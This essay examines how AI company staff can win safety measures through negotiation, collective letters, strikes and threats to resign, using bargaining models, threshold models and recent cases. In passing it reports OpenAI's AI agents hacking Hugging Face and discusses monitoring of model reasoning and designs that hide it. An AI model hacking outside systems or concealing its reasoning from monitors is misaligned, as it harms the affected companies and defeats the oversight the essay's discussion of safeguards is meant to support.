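# How AI company staff can bargain for safety: negotiation, collective pressure and the threat to resign

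## What staff bargaining over safety is, and why AI developers are open to it

Staff bargaining over safety is when people who work at an AI company try to get a safety measure from their employer by ensuring that a refusal would hurt the company. It matters most at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. Their researchers and engineers are hard to replace and can see what happens inside the company, which gives them a kind of influence that protesters, and often governments, lack.

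Suppose a research group is about to start a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The group tells its managers that it will not begin until the company installs a monitor that records what the model does on the company's own machines and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Even if the managers think the monitor would waste two weeks, they will probably install it if they expect replacing the group to take much longer. Installing the monitor is the group's ask, the specific thing staff want the company to do or stop doing. If the company installs it, that is a concession. The group's leverage is the loss it can impose on the company, which here is the delay to the run.

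Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* gives a more technical example. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order their researchers to switch to a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, and this makes the model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. The researchers could first ask questions about the design, and then refuse together to build it.

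Bargaining over safety works like bargaining over pay, except that a researcher who wins a raise keeps all the money, while one who wins a safeguard shares the benefit with everyone the model might have harmed. The researcher still bears the whole risk of annoying their employer, so staff are tempted to leave the bargaining to a colleague.

### From a quiet word to a public resignation

The mildest form is private persuasion, as when a researcher shows a manager a worrying test result and argues for a delay. This is not yet bargaining in the strict sense, because the researcher has not threatened to do anything if the manager says no, but a manager who would struggle to replace the researcher may well have that in mind. Most of these conversations never become public, so it is hard to say how often they work.

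A job candidate can also set conditions before accepting an offer, when the company has decided it wants them but they have not yet committed. They can ask for a larger alignment team (the people who work on making models follow human intentions), a whistleblowing policy or a published safety plan. If the company refuses and the candidate goes elsewhere, they can send a polite note giving the reason, and the recruiter will then have to explain to someone senior why the hire fell through. A single note probably won't change anything, but the company might respond if it received twenty. The evidence that this wins concessions is anecdotal, but candidates risk little by trying because they have no position inside the company to lose.

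A group letter shows management how many staff support a demand. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that he refuse any Pentagon contract for classified work, as Kate Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. Their letter was about military use, with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as the main fears, and not about the safety of the models themselves. But staff could send the same kind of letter about a missing safeguard. Such a letter can put pressure on management without naming a penalty, because management has to guess what the signatories will do if it ignores them.

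Staff begin to withhold work when they refuse a task, though they carry on with the rest of their job. In a strike, they stop all work for a time. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI researchers could strike even over matters where US labour law would not protect them from dismissal, because no company wants to make national news by firing dozens of them at once. That may be true of a dozen star researchers, but it is less obviously true of a junior engineer unknown to reporters.

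Staff can go further than a strike by threatening to resign. The best-known case is OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff wanted Altman back, so the case shows that the method can be powerful but not how well it works for safety demands. Like any such threat, theirs had to be credible, meaning that the company had to believe they would carry it out.

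The form of bargaining that looks strongest is resignation with a public statement. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his departure in a long social media post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Fortune (2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were racing anyway.

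Whether this last form counts as bargaining is open to doubt. A participant in the forum discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that people who resign give up all their bargaining power with their employer, and compared the move to a nuclear bomb. The threat to resign has value only while the employee is still there. Actually resigning can only bring publicity and affect how credible the next person's threat is. Publicity can help a lot. Coxon's resignation caught the attention of lawmakers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But lawmakers then have to act, and the person who resigned no longer has a say in the company's decisions.

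### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for this choice, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit means withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship, and voice means trying to improve it through communication. Hirschman (2008) repeats both definitions in *Exit and voice* and adds that the two are not mutually exclusive. Private persuasion, letters and refusals are voice, and so is a threat to resign, though its force comes from the possibility of exit. Coxon used both, speaking out as they left.

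Managers can tell from exit alone that something is wrong, but not what. Hirschman also thought that easy exit tends to weaken voice, and his example was a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about quality, and who could have pointed to exactly where the school was failing, move their children to private schools if they can afford it. The school loses its best critics and, since public money pays for it, has no financial reason to change.

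The same worry applies to safety researchers. If a developer's most alarmed staff leave one at a time, it may end up under less internal pressure than before. The analogy is imperfect, because a developer is harmed by losing skilled people in a way the school was not by losing the parents. Exit also doesn't always silence those who stay. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to discuss East Germany, where the growing flow of people out of the country in 1989 led those who wanted to remain to protest in the streets.

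In his scheme, loyalty makes people less likely to leave and, if they expect to be heard, more likely to speak up. Later research on employment found that this does not always hold for workers as it does for customers. A manager may treat a complaint as disloyalty, in which case a loyal employee keeps quiet.

Both effects seem to occur in the technology industry. Unions cover only 1.3 per cent of the US professional and technical services sector. Andrias, a professor at Columbia Law School, reports the usual explanation, which is that tech workers see themselves as professionals on the same side as management. But she also cites research suggesting that the same culture can encourage collective action. People who chose the work partly because they thought technology could benefit society feel betrayed when their employer acts against that belief. I think the outcome depends on whether staff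 are loyal to their managers, which tends to keep them quiet, or to the mission, which can lead 600 of them to sign a letter.

Looking back on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had assumed exit was generally costless unless loyalty was present, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. He had come to think that this burden could sometimes turn into a benefit, which is plausible for someone who sees the argument as the most important thing they will do that year. Exit is expensive for many AI staff, who lose unvested equity, shares or options if they leave too early. This pushes them towards voice, but it also makes a threat to leave less believable, which can weaken their complaints.

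### Why these companies are exposed

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist, says that thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology company, but very few can improve what a leading AI model does, and training more takes years. This claim is based on conversations inside the industry, not a count, but the companies' hiring behaviour fits it.

AI companies compete for the same people, so someone who resigns in protest may soon be working for a competitor or running one. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and others later founded Safe Superintelligence. A resignation can therefore hurt the employer in two ways, because it loses the person's work and a rival gains their skills. The benefit to safety is less clear, since a researcher who takes the same skills to a rival has not slowed AI development very much.

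Many staff also joined because of what the companies promised about safety. They can cite those promises when they bargain, and the company has reason to worry that news of a broken promise will put off future recruits. Companies have not always kept these promises. OpenAI presented its superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems far more capable than people, as vital, and this helped it recruit staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never gave the team the resources it had promised. The staff could not make OpenAI keep its promise, and the team lasted less than a year before its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it.

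The United States has no comprehensive law on AI, and much of what a developer must do before it trains or releases a model comes from its safety framework, the company's own published rules on which safeguards it requires. These rules are unusually easy to bargain over because the company's leadership can change them without waiting for a legislature or a regulator. If staff ask for a stricter test before release, the leadership can add it, but it can also remove the test a year later.

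None of this gives staff a veto. Brookings' venture capitalist concedes that no single employee may be able to stop a release, that leaders control the budgets for training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that when people resign in frustration, others take their places, often with similar ideas.

The scarcity of safety researchers may not last, either. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that threatening to leave works only if leaving would create a problem the company cannot solve another way. As AI systems take over more of a junior safety researcher's work, the company depends less on those researchers. The author guesses that safety researchers will be scarce for another 12 to 18 months. I would not put much weight on the number, but they do seem likely to become less scarce. The post also distinguishes safety staff, who work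 mainly on reducing the risk from AI models, from capabilities staff, who work mainly on making the models more capable, and raises the possibility that companies pay for safety research mainly to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. If so, most of the leverage belongs to capabilities staff, and safety staff can use it only when capabilities staff agree with them.

### Whistleblowing and outside campaigns

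In whistleblowing, an employee gives information about the company to a regulator, a journalist or the public. It depends on having something to reveal and on an outsider who will act on it. Bargaining requires neither a secret nor an outsider's help. The research group in the opening example has no secret to reveal, as the missing monitor may be legal and known to all staff. The group's power comes from the work it refuses to do. Bargaining usually takes several people, unless one employee is very hard to replace, whereas a single person can blow the whistle.

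An employer can describe as a leak what an employee regards as ordinary professional conversation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. The three say that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies having shared any of its intellectual property. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. The three warned that their dismissal was already making former colleagues more cautious.

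Protesters, customers, investors and lawmakers can all put pressure on a developer, and a supplier of chips or computing power could apply a great deal of it, but none of these outsiders can refuse to build the model. They also know less than staff, who are close enough to the technology to tell which fixes might help and which would backfire, and who can often see a risk before a regulator has heard of it. A campaigner who demands "more safety testing" may get a test that the company was going to run anyway, and would have trouble finding out. Outsiders do have the advantage of holding no unvested equity and having no manager. Their pressure can also strengthen the bargaining position of staff, who can then present their request as an easy way for the company to end an embarrassment.

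Staff have bargaining power, and the companies have reasons to listen. To judge how much this improves safety, we need to establish from the record when staff win and when the company waits for them to tire, whether concessions last after the people who won them return to work or leave for a rival, and what happens when the company is not sincere. A sincere company here means one whose leaders want to keep a safety promise even when doing so is against the company's interests and nobody is checking. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives at the two companies were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Several of the workers doubted that their management took safety seriously.

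## How a threat to leave can win a concession

The managers in the monitor example compared what they would lose by granting the request with what they would lose by refusing it. Bargaining theory begins with the same comparison. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if the two never agree. For a researcher this may be a job at a rival, and for the company it means carrying on with the remaining staff and anyone it can hire. Neither side should accept a deal that leaves it worse off than its outside option, so the two outside options set the limits of any bargain.

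Usually many possible deals do. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick one. He measured each side's gain from a deal as the improvement over its outside option, multiplied the two gains together and chose the deal with the largest product. If a deal is worth S to the staff and F to the firm, and having no deal is worth s and f, the solution is the deal that maximises

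(S − s) × (F − f)

Nash showed that the rule of multiplying the two sides' gains follows from three conditions: no other available deal would be better for both sides, two sides in identical positions gain equally, and ruling out deals they would not have chosen doesn't change the one they do choose. When the two sides can pay each other, the rule becomes an equal split of the joint gain.

To take an invented example, suppose a company gains $50 million a year by keeping a team instead of replacing it, and the team gains $10 million by staying instead of taking its best offer elsewhere. The joint gain is $60 million, so each side should end up with $30 million. The company therefore gives the team $20 million, in pay or in anything else the team values as much. If a rival raises its offer to the team by $10 million, the joint gain falls to $50 million and the company must give $25 million.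 If instead software takes over some of the team's work, and the company gains only $30 million by keeping the team, it gives only $10 million. The writer Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, warns that AI researchers who automate their own work will weaken their position in this way.

Requests for safeguards fit Nash's first theory of bargaining badly in some ways. Nash assumed that each side knows the other's preferences perfectly, but a manager has to guess how much a researcher cares about a safeguard. Many safeguards are also all or nothing. A team could offer a pay cut to cover half the cost of a monitor, but people rarely bargain like that. Nash also left out threats, because he assumed that neither side could hurt the other without its consent. He added them later in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

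### Making the threat believable

A researcher who has a good offer elsewhere, and would take it if the company refused the monitor, only needs to tell the manager so. But if the researcher would rather stay even after a refusal, leaving would hurt both sides, and a manager who knows this can ignore the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that to make such a threat work, people must first bind themselves, so that backing down would be worse for them than carrying it out.

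He illustrated this with the sale of a house. A buyer who values it at $20,000 wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. The buyer gives up his freedom to compromise by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

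AI staff have few devices as neat as that bet. They can stake their reputations by announcing a demand in public, but Schelling pointed out that this works only if outsiders can see both the demand and the outcome. A researcher who gives a manager a private ultimatum and then stays risks little embarrassment. Organisers can also stir up the members until the negotiators could not accept less even if they wanted to, as Schelling described union officials doing before wage talks. But management may have committed itself too, in which case the talks break down even though neither side wanted that.

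A threat to leave can work even if carrying it out would hurt the staff more than the company. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on threats between states, rejects the common belief that it can't. Schelling made the same point with the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The threat can succeed if the other driver believes it. This matters to staff because losing a job usually hurts a researcher more than losing a researcher hurts a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

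The wording of the threat also matters. Suppose a team threatens to resign if the company becomes reckless. When the time comes, the team and the managers will both prefer to decide that it hasn't, and the managers can foresee this. Schelling therefore advised tying a threat to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgement.

Even a well-worded threat can fail if it comes too late. Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to act before it could be made, or to become committed to acting. Staff cannot deter a company from a training run it has already finished. A publicly announced launch date offers the company a similar but weaker defence, because it can still postpone if it is willing to look foolish.

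### When the company should give way

A small model puts these pieces together. Let p be the chance, as the company sees it, that staff will leave if it refuses. Let L be the loss if they do, and C the cost of granting the ask. Refusing costs the company p × L on average and conceding costs it C, so it should concede when

p × L > C

Staff will leave only if they value what they would gain more than what they would lose. The gains are a clear conscience, the next job and whatever good the departure might do. The losses are unvested equity, friends, influence inside the company and, for some, the right to stay in the country. The company cannot observe the gains directly, but it knows a lot about the losses because it wrote the equity agreements. The more staff would lose by leaving, the lower the company's estimate of p will be.

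In a hypothetical case, forty researchers want a safeguard that would cost $30 million. Each departure would cost the company $5 million in delay and recruitment, or $200 million if all forty left. The safeguard would cost 15 per cent of that, so the company should concede once it thinks there is more than a 15 per cent chance that all forty will leave. The threat can therefore work even if the company thinks they will probably stay.

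A researcher acting alone cannot win this safeguard. Even if the company were certain the researcher would leave, refusing would cost it $5 million, while conceding would cost $30 million. At least seven researchers would have to threaten to leave, and if only seven did, the company would have to be nearly sure they meant it.

The example so far assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the number of people who leave, which probably understates the loss when a whole team goes. When one person leaves, colleagues can take over the code and train a replacement, but if everyone leaves, nobody remains who knows why the system works as it does. If losing all forty at once would cost $400 million instead of $200 million, the company should concede when the chance of their leaving is above 7.5 per cent.

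| Who threatens to leave | Loss if they go | The company should concede if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | $5 million | No value of p is enough |
| Seven researchers | $35 million | 86 per cent |
| All forty, losses in proportion | $200 million | 15 per cent |
| All forty, extra loss when the whole team goes | $400 million | 7.5 per cent |

Because of the extra loss, the staff can strengthen their threat by agreeing to act together, even if none of them becomes more determined to leave. If the forty decide separately, each with a 15 per cent chance of leaving, the company can expect about six departures and a loss of $30 million. The chance that all forty leave is practically nil. If they agree to stay or leave together, with the same 15 per cent chance of leaving, the expected loss is 15 per cent of $400 million, or $60 million, which is twice as much.

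The cost of an ask is harder to estimate than these round numbers suggest. Some safeguards benefit the company, for example by preventing an embarrassing failure, and C should be the cost minus that benefit. But conceding can also set a precedent. A company that gives way to one team may expect others to make demands, and Schelling observed that the side with many other negotiations in progress can convincingly say it dare not concede in this one. An employer with several thousand staff is in that position, so a $30 million safeguard may seem to its managers like a much larger concession.

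Competition can make a concession too expensive for staff to win by threatening to leave. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had put their names to the view that no single lab could slow down alone without losing too much ground. If a six-month pause would cost a company $2 billion in lost ground, the forty researchers could not win it even if everyone knew they would leave. Lovely reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to stop those employers from automating AI research, which is what the employers want most. Staff will probably do best by asking for safeguards that cost the company little and are valuable to everyone else.

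The company can also pay people to stay, rather than concede or refuse. A retention bonus of $500,000 for each of the forty would cost $20 million, and would be better value than the safeguard if it brought p below 5 per cent. That should worry anyone who wants the safeguard, because a company that takes a threat seriously may respond by making the next one harder to carry out.

### Getting enough people to join

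In a group of forty, each person is strongly tempted to leave the bargaining to colleagues, which economists call free riding. One person's absence hardly weakens the threat, raising the break-even chance only from 15 to 15.4 per cent. But everyone can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody will make the threat.

The problem is a little less severe than it looks, because nobody has to resign if the threat succeeds. Each person mainly needs confidence that enough others will join. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied how fragile that confidence can be. He defined a person's threshold as the share of a group they would have to see join before joining themselves. One of his applications was strikes, where he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because striking with only a few others is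 dangerous for people who are easy to dismiss. By the same reasoning, a researcher on a work visa should have a higher threshold than a citizen with savings.

In a hypothetical group of ten researchers deciding whether to sign a threat to resign, one will sign alone. Another will sign once there is one name on the page, another once there are two, and so on up to a colleague who waits for nine. Each signature brings the next, and all ten sign. If the person who was waiting for one name waits for two instead, the first researcher signs and nobody follows. In Granovetter's own example, 100 people are in a square where a riot may start, and the same change cuts the number of rioters from 100 to one.

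A manager who saw the letter with only one name on it would naturally conclude that the staff didn't care, although they cared almost exactly as much as the group in which all ten signed. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a company's staff are content. A long list of names can overstate their commitment, because someone who waited for nine others to sign may also be the first to accept a retention bonus.

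Real people don't follow fixed thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes joined early, held back or dropped out by chance. A little of this randomness made the outcome less dependent on a single gap in the thresholds. It could also start a movement in a group where nobody had been willing to go first, and its effects were stronger in larger groups. This is mildly encouraging for staff at a big company, but the simulated members could join and drop out freely, whereas a researcher who resigns too early usually can't reverse the decision.

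*Why I left Google DeepMind* describes an attempt to start a movement to hold the company to its commitment against supporting killer robots. Over several months, its author asked many people to act, including senior figures known for their concern about AI ethics and safety, and nearly all declined. They may have been willing to act only after many others had, or they may have disagreed, or thought that a public stand would do no good. One person's account isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the same problem arises with most failed attempts to organise.

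Conditional pledges are meant to remove the need for someone to go first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers promise to stop advancing AI for some months if at least a set number of employees at each frontier lab promise the same. An outside website would publish running totals but keep the names confidential until every lab reached its number. The proposal is untested. In the ten-person example, a pledge that takes effect at ten signatures would work even with the gap, because the person waiting for two names and the person waiting for nine would both know that nothing binds them until all ten have signed.

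A pledge still has to frighten the company's managers. The proposal's author thinks signatories probably need a way to withdraw if their circumstances change, which is reasonable, since someone may fall ill or move to another employer. But Schelling warned that a loophole weakens a threat if the other side can see it. Managers who know that people can withdraw will wonder how many would do so in the last week, and they may offer a few of them incentives to withdraw.

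### After a refusal

If the company refuses to concede, staff who threatened to resign must decide whether to do so, even though resigning can no longer prevent the refusal. Schelling noted that by this stage both sides would like a way out of the threat, and that only the commitment itself gives the person who made it a reason to carry it out.

Suppose the forty researchers do resign. Unless they are willing to return, the company can't get them back by installing the safeguard later, so they have lost their leverage. Their departure may make the next group's threat more believable, but they will no longer be there to benefit. A union or another lasting organisation could keep a reputation for carrying out threats and use it repeatedly. Schelling saw the same advantage in insurance companies, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because they have future cases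 to think about.

If the company refuses and the researchers stay, their next threat will be weaker. Suppose managers think there is a one in five chance that the team is serious, and that a serious team would leave 70 per cent of the time while an unserious one never would. This makes p 14 per cent, just too low to win the $30 million safeguard, so the company refuses and the team stays. The managers should now put the chance that the team was serious at about 7 per cent, which lowers p to about 5 per cent. The team could previously have won any safeguard costing less than $28 million, but now the limit is about $10 million.

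A partial concession can spare both sides this outcome. Schelling thought that people who back down need an excuse, preferably a new reading of their original position that the other side can accept. If the company offers a cheaper monitor, the researchers can say that this was what they had wanted all along, and their next threat will lose less credibility. But they may accept a monitor that doesn't work, just to get out of an awkward position.

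Staff can also make a series of small threats instead of a single threat to resign. Schelling recommended dividing a large threat in this way, so that the other side sees the first few carried out and believes the rest. According to Lovely, Google DeepMind staff in the UK who voted in 2026 to unionise, largely over military contracts, discussed a similar tactic, "research strikes". Strikers would stop doing work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but carry on with minor updates to avoid detection. They would give up much less than by resigning, and could strike again the next month. But because the strikes would be secret, managers might mistake one for a slow month and not realise that they were under pressure.

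The company can use small steps too. If staff have threatened to resign if it abandons its safety testing, the company might shorten one test in March and make another optional in June. No single change looks like the event they warned about. Schelling saw this as a good defence against a threat that can be carried out only all at once.

When the most worried people leave, the harm to the remaining group can be out of proportion to how many left. In the ten-person example, if the one researcher who would have signed alone resigns, nobody signs, because the other nine are all waiting for somebody else. This happens even though the average level of concern has barely changed. Hirschman worried that a declining school loses its best critics, and in the threshold model, losing just one may be enough to stop the others from acting. The company will probably also replace those who leave with people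 who knew about the resignations and were willing to join anyway.

On the other hand, a public resignation can begin the bargaining. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Fortune reported that two current employees had publicly backed some of his claims. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. Fortune did not report that either employee made a demand or a threat, so the episode is better evidence that departures can encourage others to speak up than that they increase leverage. In the short run, a departure may also make the remaining members of a team harder to replace, because fewer people understand the work.

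### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Many safety researchers took the job because they were worried about AI, so their threat to leave over a missing safeguard is believable, but losing them may not hurt the company very much. Capabilities researchers can delay the next model by leaving, which makes L large, but fewer of them may be willing to give up their jobs over a safeguard. Some may want to go faster than management does.

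Safety and capabilities researchers can win a safeguard together that neither group could win alone. In an invented example, losing a safety researcher costs the company $1 million and losing a capabilities researcher costs it $5 million. A safety team of forty has a 40 per cent chance of leaving over a safeguard that costs $30 million, and a capabilities team of the same size has a 10 per cent chance. The expected cost to the company is $16 million from the safety team's threat and $20 million from the capabilities team's. Neither exceeds the cost of the safeguard, but the total of $36 million does. The safety team can also explain to the capabilities team why the safeguard matters, which might make its members more likely to leave.

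People disagree about how much leverage safety staff have by themselves. In the comments on *AI safety has 12 months left*, one person asserted that safety researchers already have none, and another replied that this was "really, really false". The post itself gives a reason to agree with the first commenter. It argues that, from a purely commercial point of view, safety teams slow down releases and leak internal disputes. Managers who see them that way may be glad when the team resigns, which would make L zero or even negative. That seems too pessimistic for a company that sells to cautious businesses or has to answer to regulators, since it needs people who can show that its models are safe enough to use. It also gives too little weight to the capabilities researchers who would be alarmed to see the safety team go. Still, a safety team planning to threaten resignation should first find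 out whether the company's leaders would object to losing it.

### Bargaining before joining

A job candidate has some bargaining advantages over employees. The candidate doesn't risk losing unvested equity or annoying a manager. Turning down an offer means giving up the pay, but a strong candidate usually has another offer that is nearly as good, so a threat to go elsewhere is easy to believe. The company also knows that its rivals may want the same person.

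A candidate's leverage has the same limit as a single employee's. If losing the candidate would cost the company $5 million, it won't spend $30 million on a larger alignment team to avoid that. It might well agree to a whistleblowing policy that costs $1 million, since a 20 per cent chance of losing the candidate is enough to justify it. Bigger changes depend on many candidates asking for the same thing, and the free-rider problem is worse for candidates than for employees because most candidates have never met.

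An anonymous employee of one of the AI companies made most of the case for trying anyway, on an online forum. The employee advises candidates to present each request as a doubt that the company could easily remove. Those who accept an offer are advised to publicly praise whatever safety practice attracted them, so that the company learns what works in recruitment.

The employee says they have seen people with job offers win concessions and have heard recruiters say that such requests influence strategy. They don't say which companies made concessions, what the concessions were or how often this happened. They also cite Google, which changed its sexual harassment rules and let a Pentagon contract lapse after mass protests by its staff. Those protesters already worked at Google, so the example is weak evidence of what a candidate can achieve.

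A candidate's bargaining position changes once they have signed, whatever they won beforehand. DeepMind's founders bargained on a far larger scale when they sold their company to Google in 2014. Lovely, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, recounts that they turned down an offer from Facebook worth twice as much to them, in part because Mark Zuckerberg would not let an independent body oversee the ethics of their technology. Google promised that militaries would never use DeepMind's work and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) that DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away from Google. Google responded by raising salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

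## How insiders choose an ask and check that it is kept

Google set up the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had bargained for, but it met only once. A company can technically keep a promise like this with almost no effort, so people who bargain over safety have to decide exactly what to ask for and how they will check whether they got it. Staff usually do both better than outsiders, though they see less of what happens inside the company than one might expect.

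### What staff can see

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains the advantage staff have over governments in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. If employees can threaten to quit, the company may agree to changes up to some total burden, and the employees can pick the ones that reduce risk most within that limit. A government has to choose its safeguards in advance and favour those that an outsider can check, and companies then lobby to alter them. Shlegeris argues that staff can choose well and judge whether the company has complied "because they work there".

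Outsiders mostly guess at what a safeguard costs. In an exchange on the blog Strange Loop Canon, one writer estimated that safety testing would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of training a model. People who worked at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1 per cent. Their figure may be a little high, because the tests would slow their own work. But staff need to know if a safeguard is more expensive than it looks, because they may otherwise use their leverage on a demand they can't win.

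Staff also hear about plans while there is still time to change them. In the summer of 2026, some AI company workers were discussing designs for new models that would write down less of their reasoning, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By August, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal that companies agree to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Balesni had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. A news site reported on 1 September that OpenAI's latest model revealed less of its thinking, so anyone who learned of the matter from that story was weeks behind these staff.

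Balesni knew whom to approach, which is hard to work out from an organisation chart. An employee may know that the launch meeting on Friday only confirms what two people settled on Tuesday, and that one of them is worried about the test results. A campaigner who didn't know this would write to the chief executive on Thursday, after the decision had been made.

Outsiders know least about how a company allocates its staff and its compute (the chips that train and run its models). In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had to use a rough estimate of how many people the companies employed on safety. An employee can count the team and notice when half of it has spent the month on a product launch. Compute is harder to see even from inside, and the public is unlikely to see it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)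 lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

### Ten people with little influence

In an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris asked how useful such knowledge would be at an imagined AI developer in a great hurry, whose leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but don't take seriously the possibility that their own models will act against them. He thinks ten employees who do take it seriously could still reduce the danger substantially if they are thoughtful.

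He reasons that many startups let whoever is willing to do a job get on with it, so the ten could introduce some measures without winning a formal decision. They would have to be careful, because they are safe only while it is easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures must therefore use few resources (he sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's compute) and make almost no work for anyone else, because the company will drop a measure that slows another team down. They can do complicated work as long as it stays inside their own group. In the earlier model's terms, the ten can impose hardly any loss on the company, so they look for measures with a cost close to zero.

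Outsiders could also help the ten by developing safety measures for them to install, and far more people worry about these risks outside such a company than inside it. If one careless company is well ahead of the rest, Shlegeris suggests that its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize safety research that the ten at the leading company could adopt.

Several commenters thought the post was too optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost no useful measures can be carried out without disrupting other people's work, since even finding things out means bothering people. Another agreed, saying that a hurried company treats a system that barely works as finished, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that he was thinking mainly of AI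 the company uses internally. His critic then conceded that checking internal use afterward might cause little enough trouble to last.

They also disagreed about how much compute the ten would get. Ten people among a thousand researchers might expect 1 per cent. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his figure to 3 per cent thought that many of the ten's requests would be so obviously reasonable that they would get more than their share. The critic from Google estimated about 0.3 per cent, because safety work needs less compute than training new models and the company presumably values it less. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Three per cent of that is $1.5 billion, and 0.3 per cent is $150 million. A careless company seems unlikely to give ten people $1.5 billion to spend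 on something it doesn't believe in. But the critic thought that even 0.3 per cent was enough for useful work, so the doubt about influence is more serious.

It also matters who the ten are. The critics thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, and one reply accepted that some of them would need hustle and political skill that are unusual in the field. The company might also learn that people who worry about these risks cause trouble, and stop hiring them. It might forbid them to publish evidence of danger. One commenter suggested choosing measures that also improve the product, such as catching users' attempts to get round its safeguards, which would at least give the ten some commercial allies.

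Nobody in the discussion cited a real group of ten that had succeeded or failed, so the discussion remains an argument about how companies work, between people who know some of them well. Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few employees using measures that require little from their company will be an important source of safety, but he has become somewhat more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

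### What makes a good ask

Even staff who can push for safeguards that aren't nearly free should start with what each one would cost the company. Suppose managers would spend up to $30 million to keep a team from carrying out its threat. The team could demand one $30 million safeguard that cuts the chance of a serious incident by three percentage points, or three $10 million safeguards that cut it by two points, two points and one point. The three cheaper safeguards are better, unless they all guard against the same failure. An outsider who didn't know the prices might well demand the expensive one.

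Nobody can really measure those percentage points, but staff can often rank safeguards by asking what each would have changed in the last incident or near miss. If a safeguard would have changed nothing, asking for it may be mostly for show. A former OpenAI employee commented under *Ten people on the inside* that many policies pushed by safety people, including himself, had been valuable mainly as signals. Redwood Research warns that if employees are angry but haven't thought much about the details, the company will do whatever most easily calms them down.

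An ask should also be specific enough that people can clearly tell whether the company has met it. "Improve monitoring" is too vague, but "alert a person within ten minutes when a model tries to reach the internet without permission" is specific enough, or nearly so. One decent test is whether the manager who opposed the safeguard and the researcher who demanded it would agree on whether it is in place.

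An ask needs a date, because without one a manager can truthfully say for years that the work is under way. The date should fall before the decision that the safeguard is meant to affect, since a test completed after the model's release is of little use. Astral Codex Ten suggests, for example, that organised staff demand that companies hire independent evaluators with employee-level access by a set time.

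Finally, somebody on the staff side must be able to see the evidence. If nobody can, the ask should include access to it. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them. A sincere company should therefore welcome an employee who can check, since that person's word is more credible than a press release.

These tests can conflict. "Publish a safety report by 1 June" takes few resources and has a date, and anyone can see whether the company has done it, but the report may not make anybody safer. An ask that passes every test can still be refused. Shlegeris points out that the company's willingness may depend less on the resources an ask takes than on how easy it is to understand and who else happens to like it. For example, a company is more likely to agree to a safeguard that its security department has wanted for a year.

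### From "take safety seriously" to a share of compute

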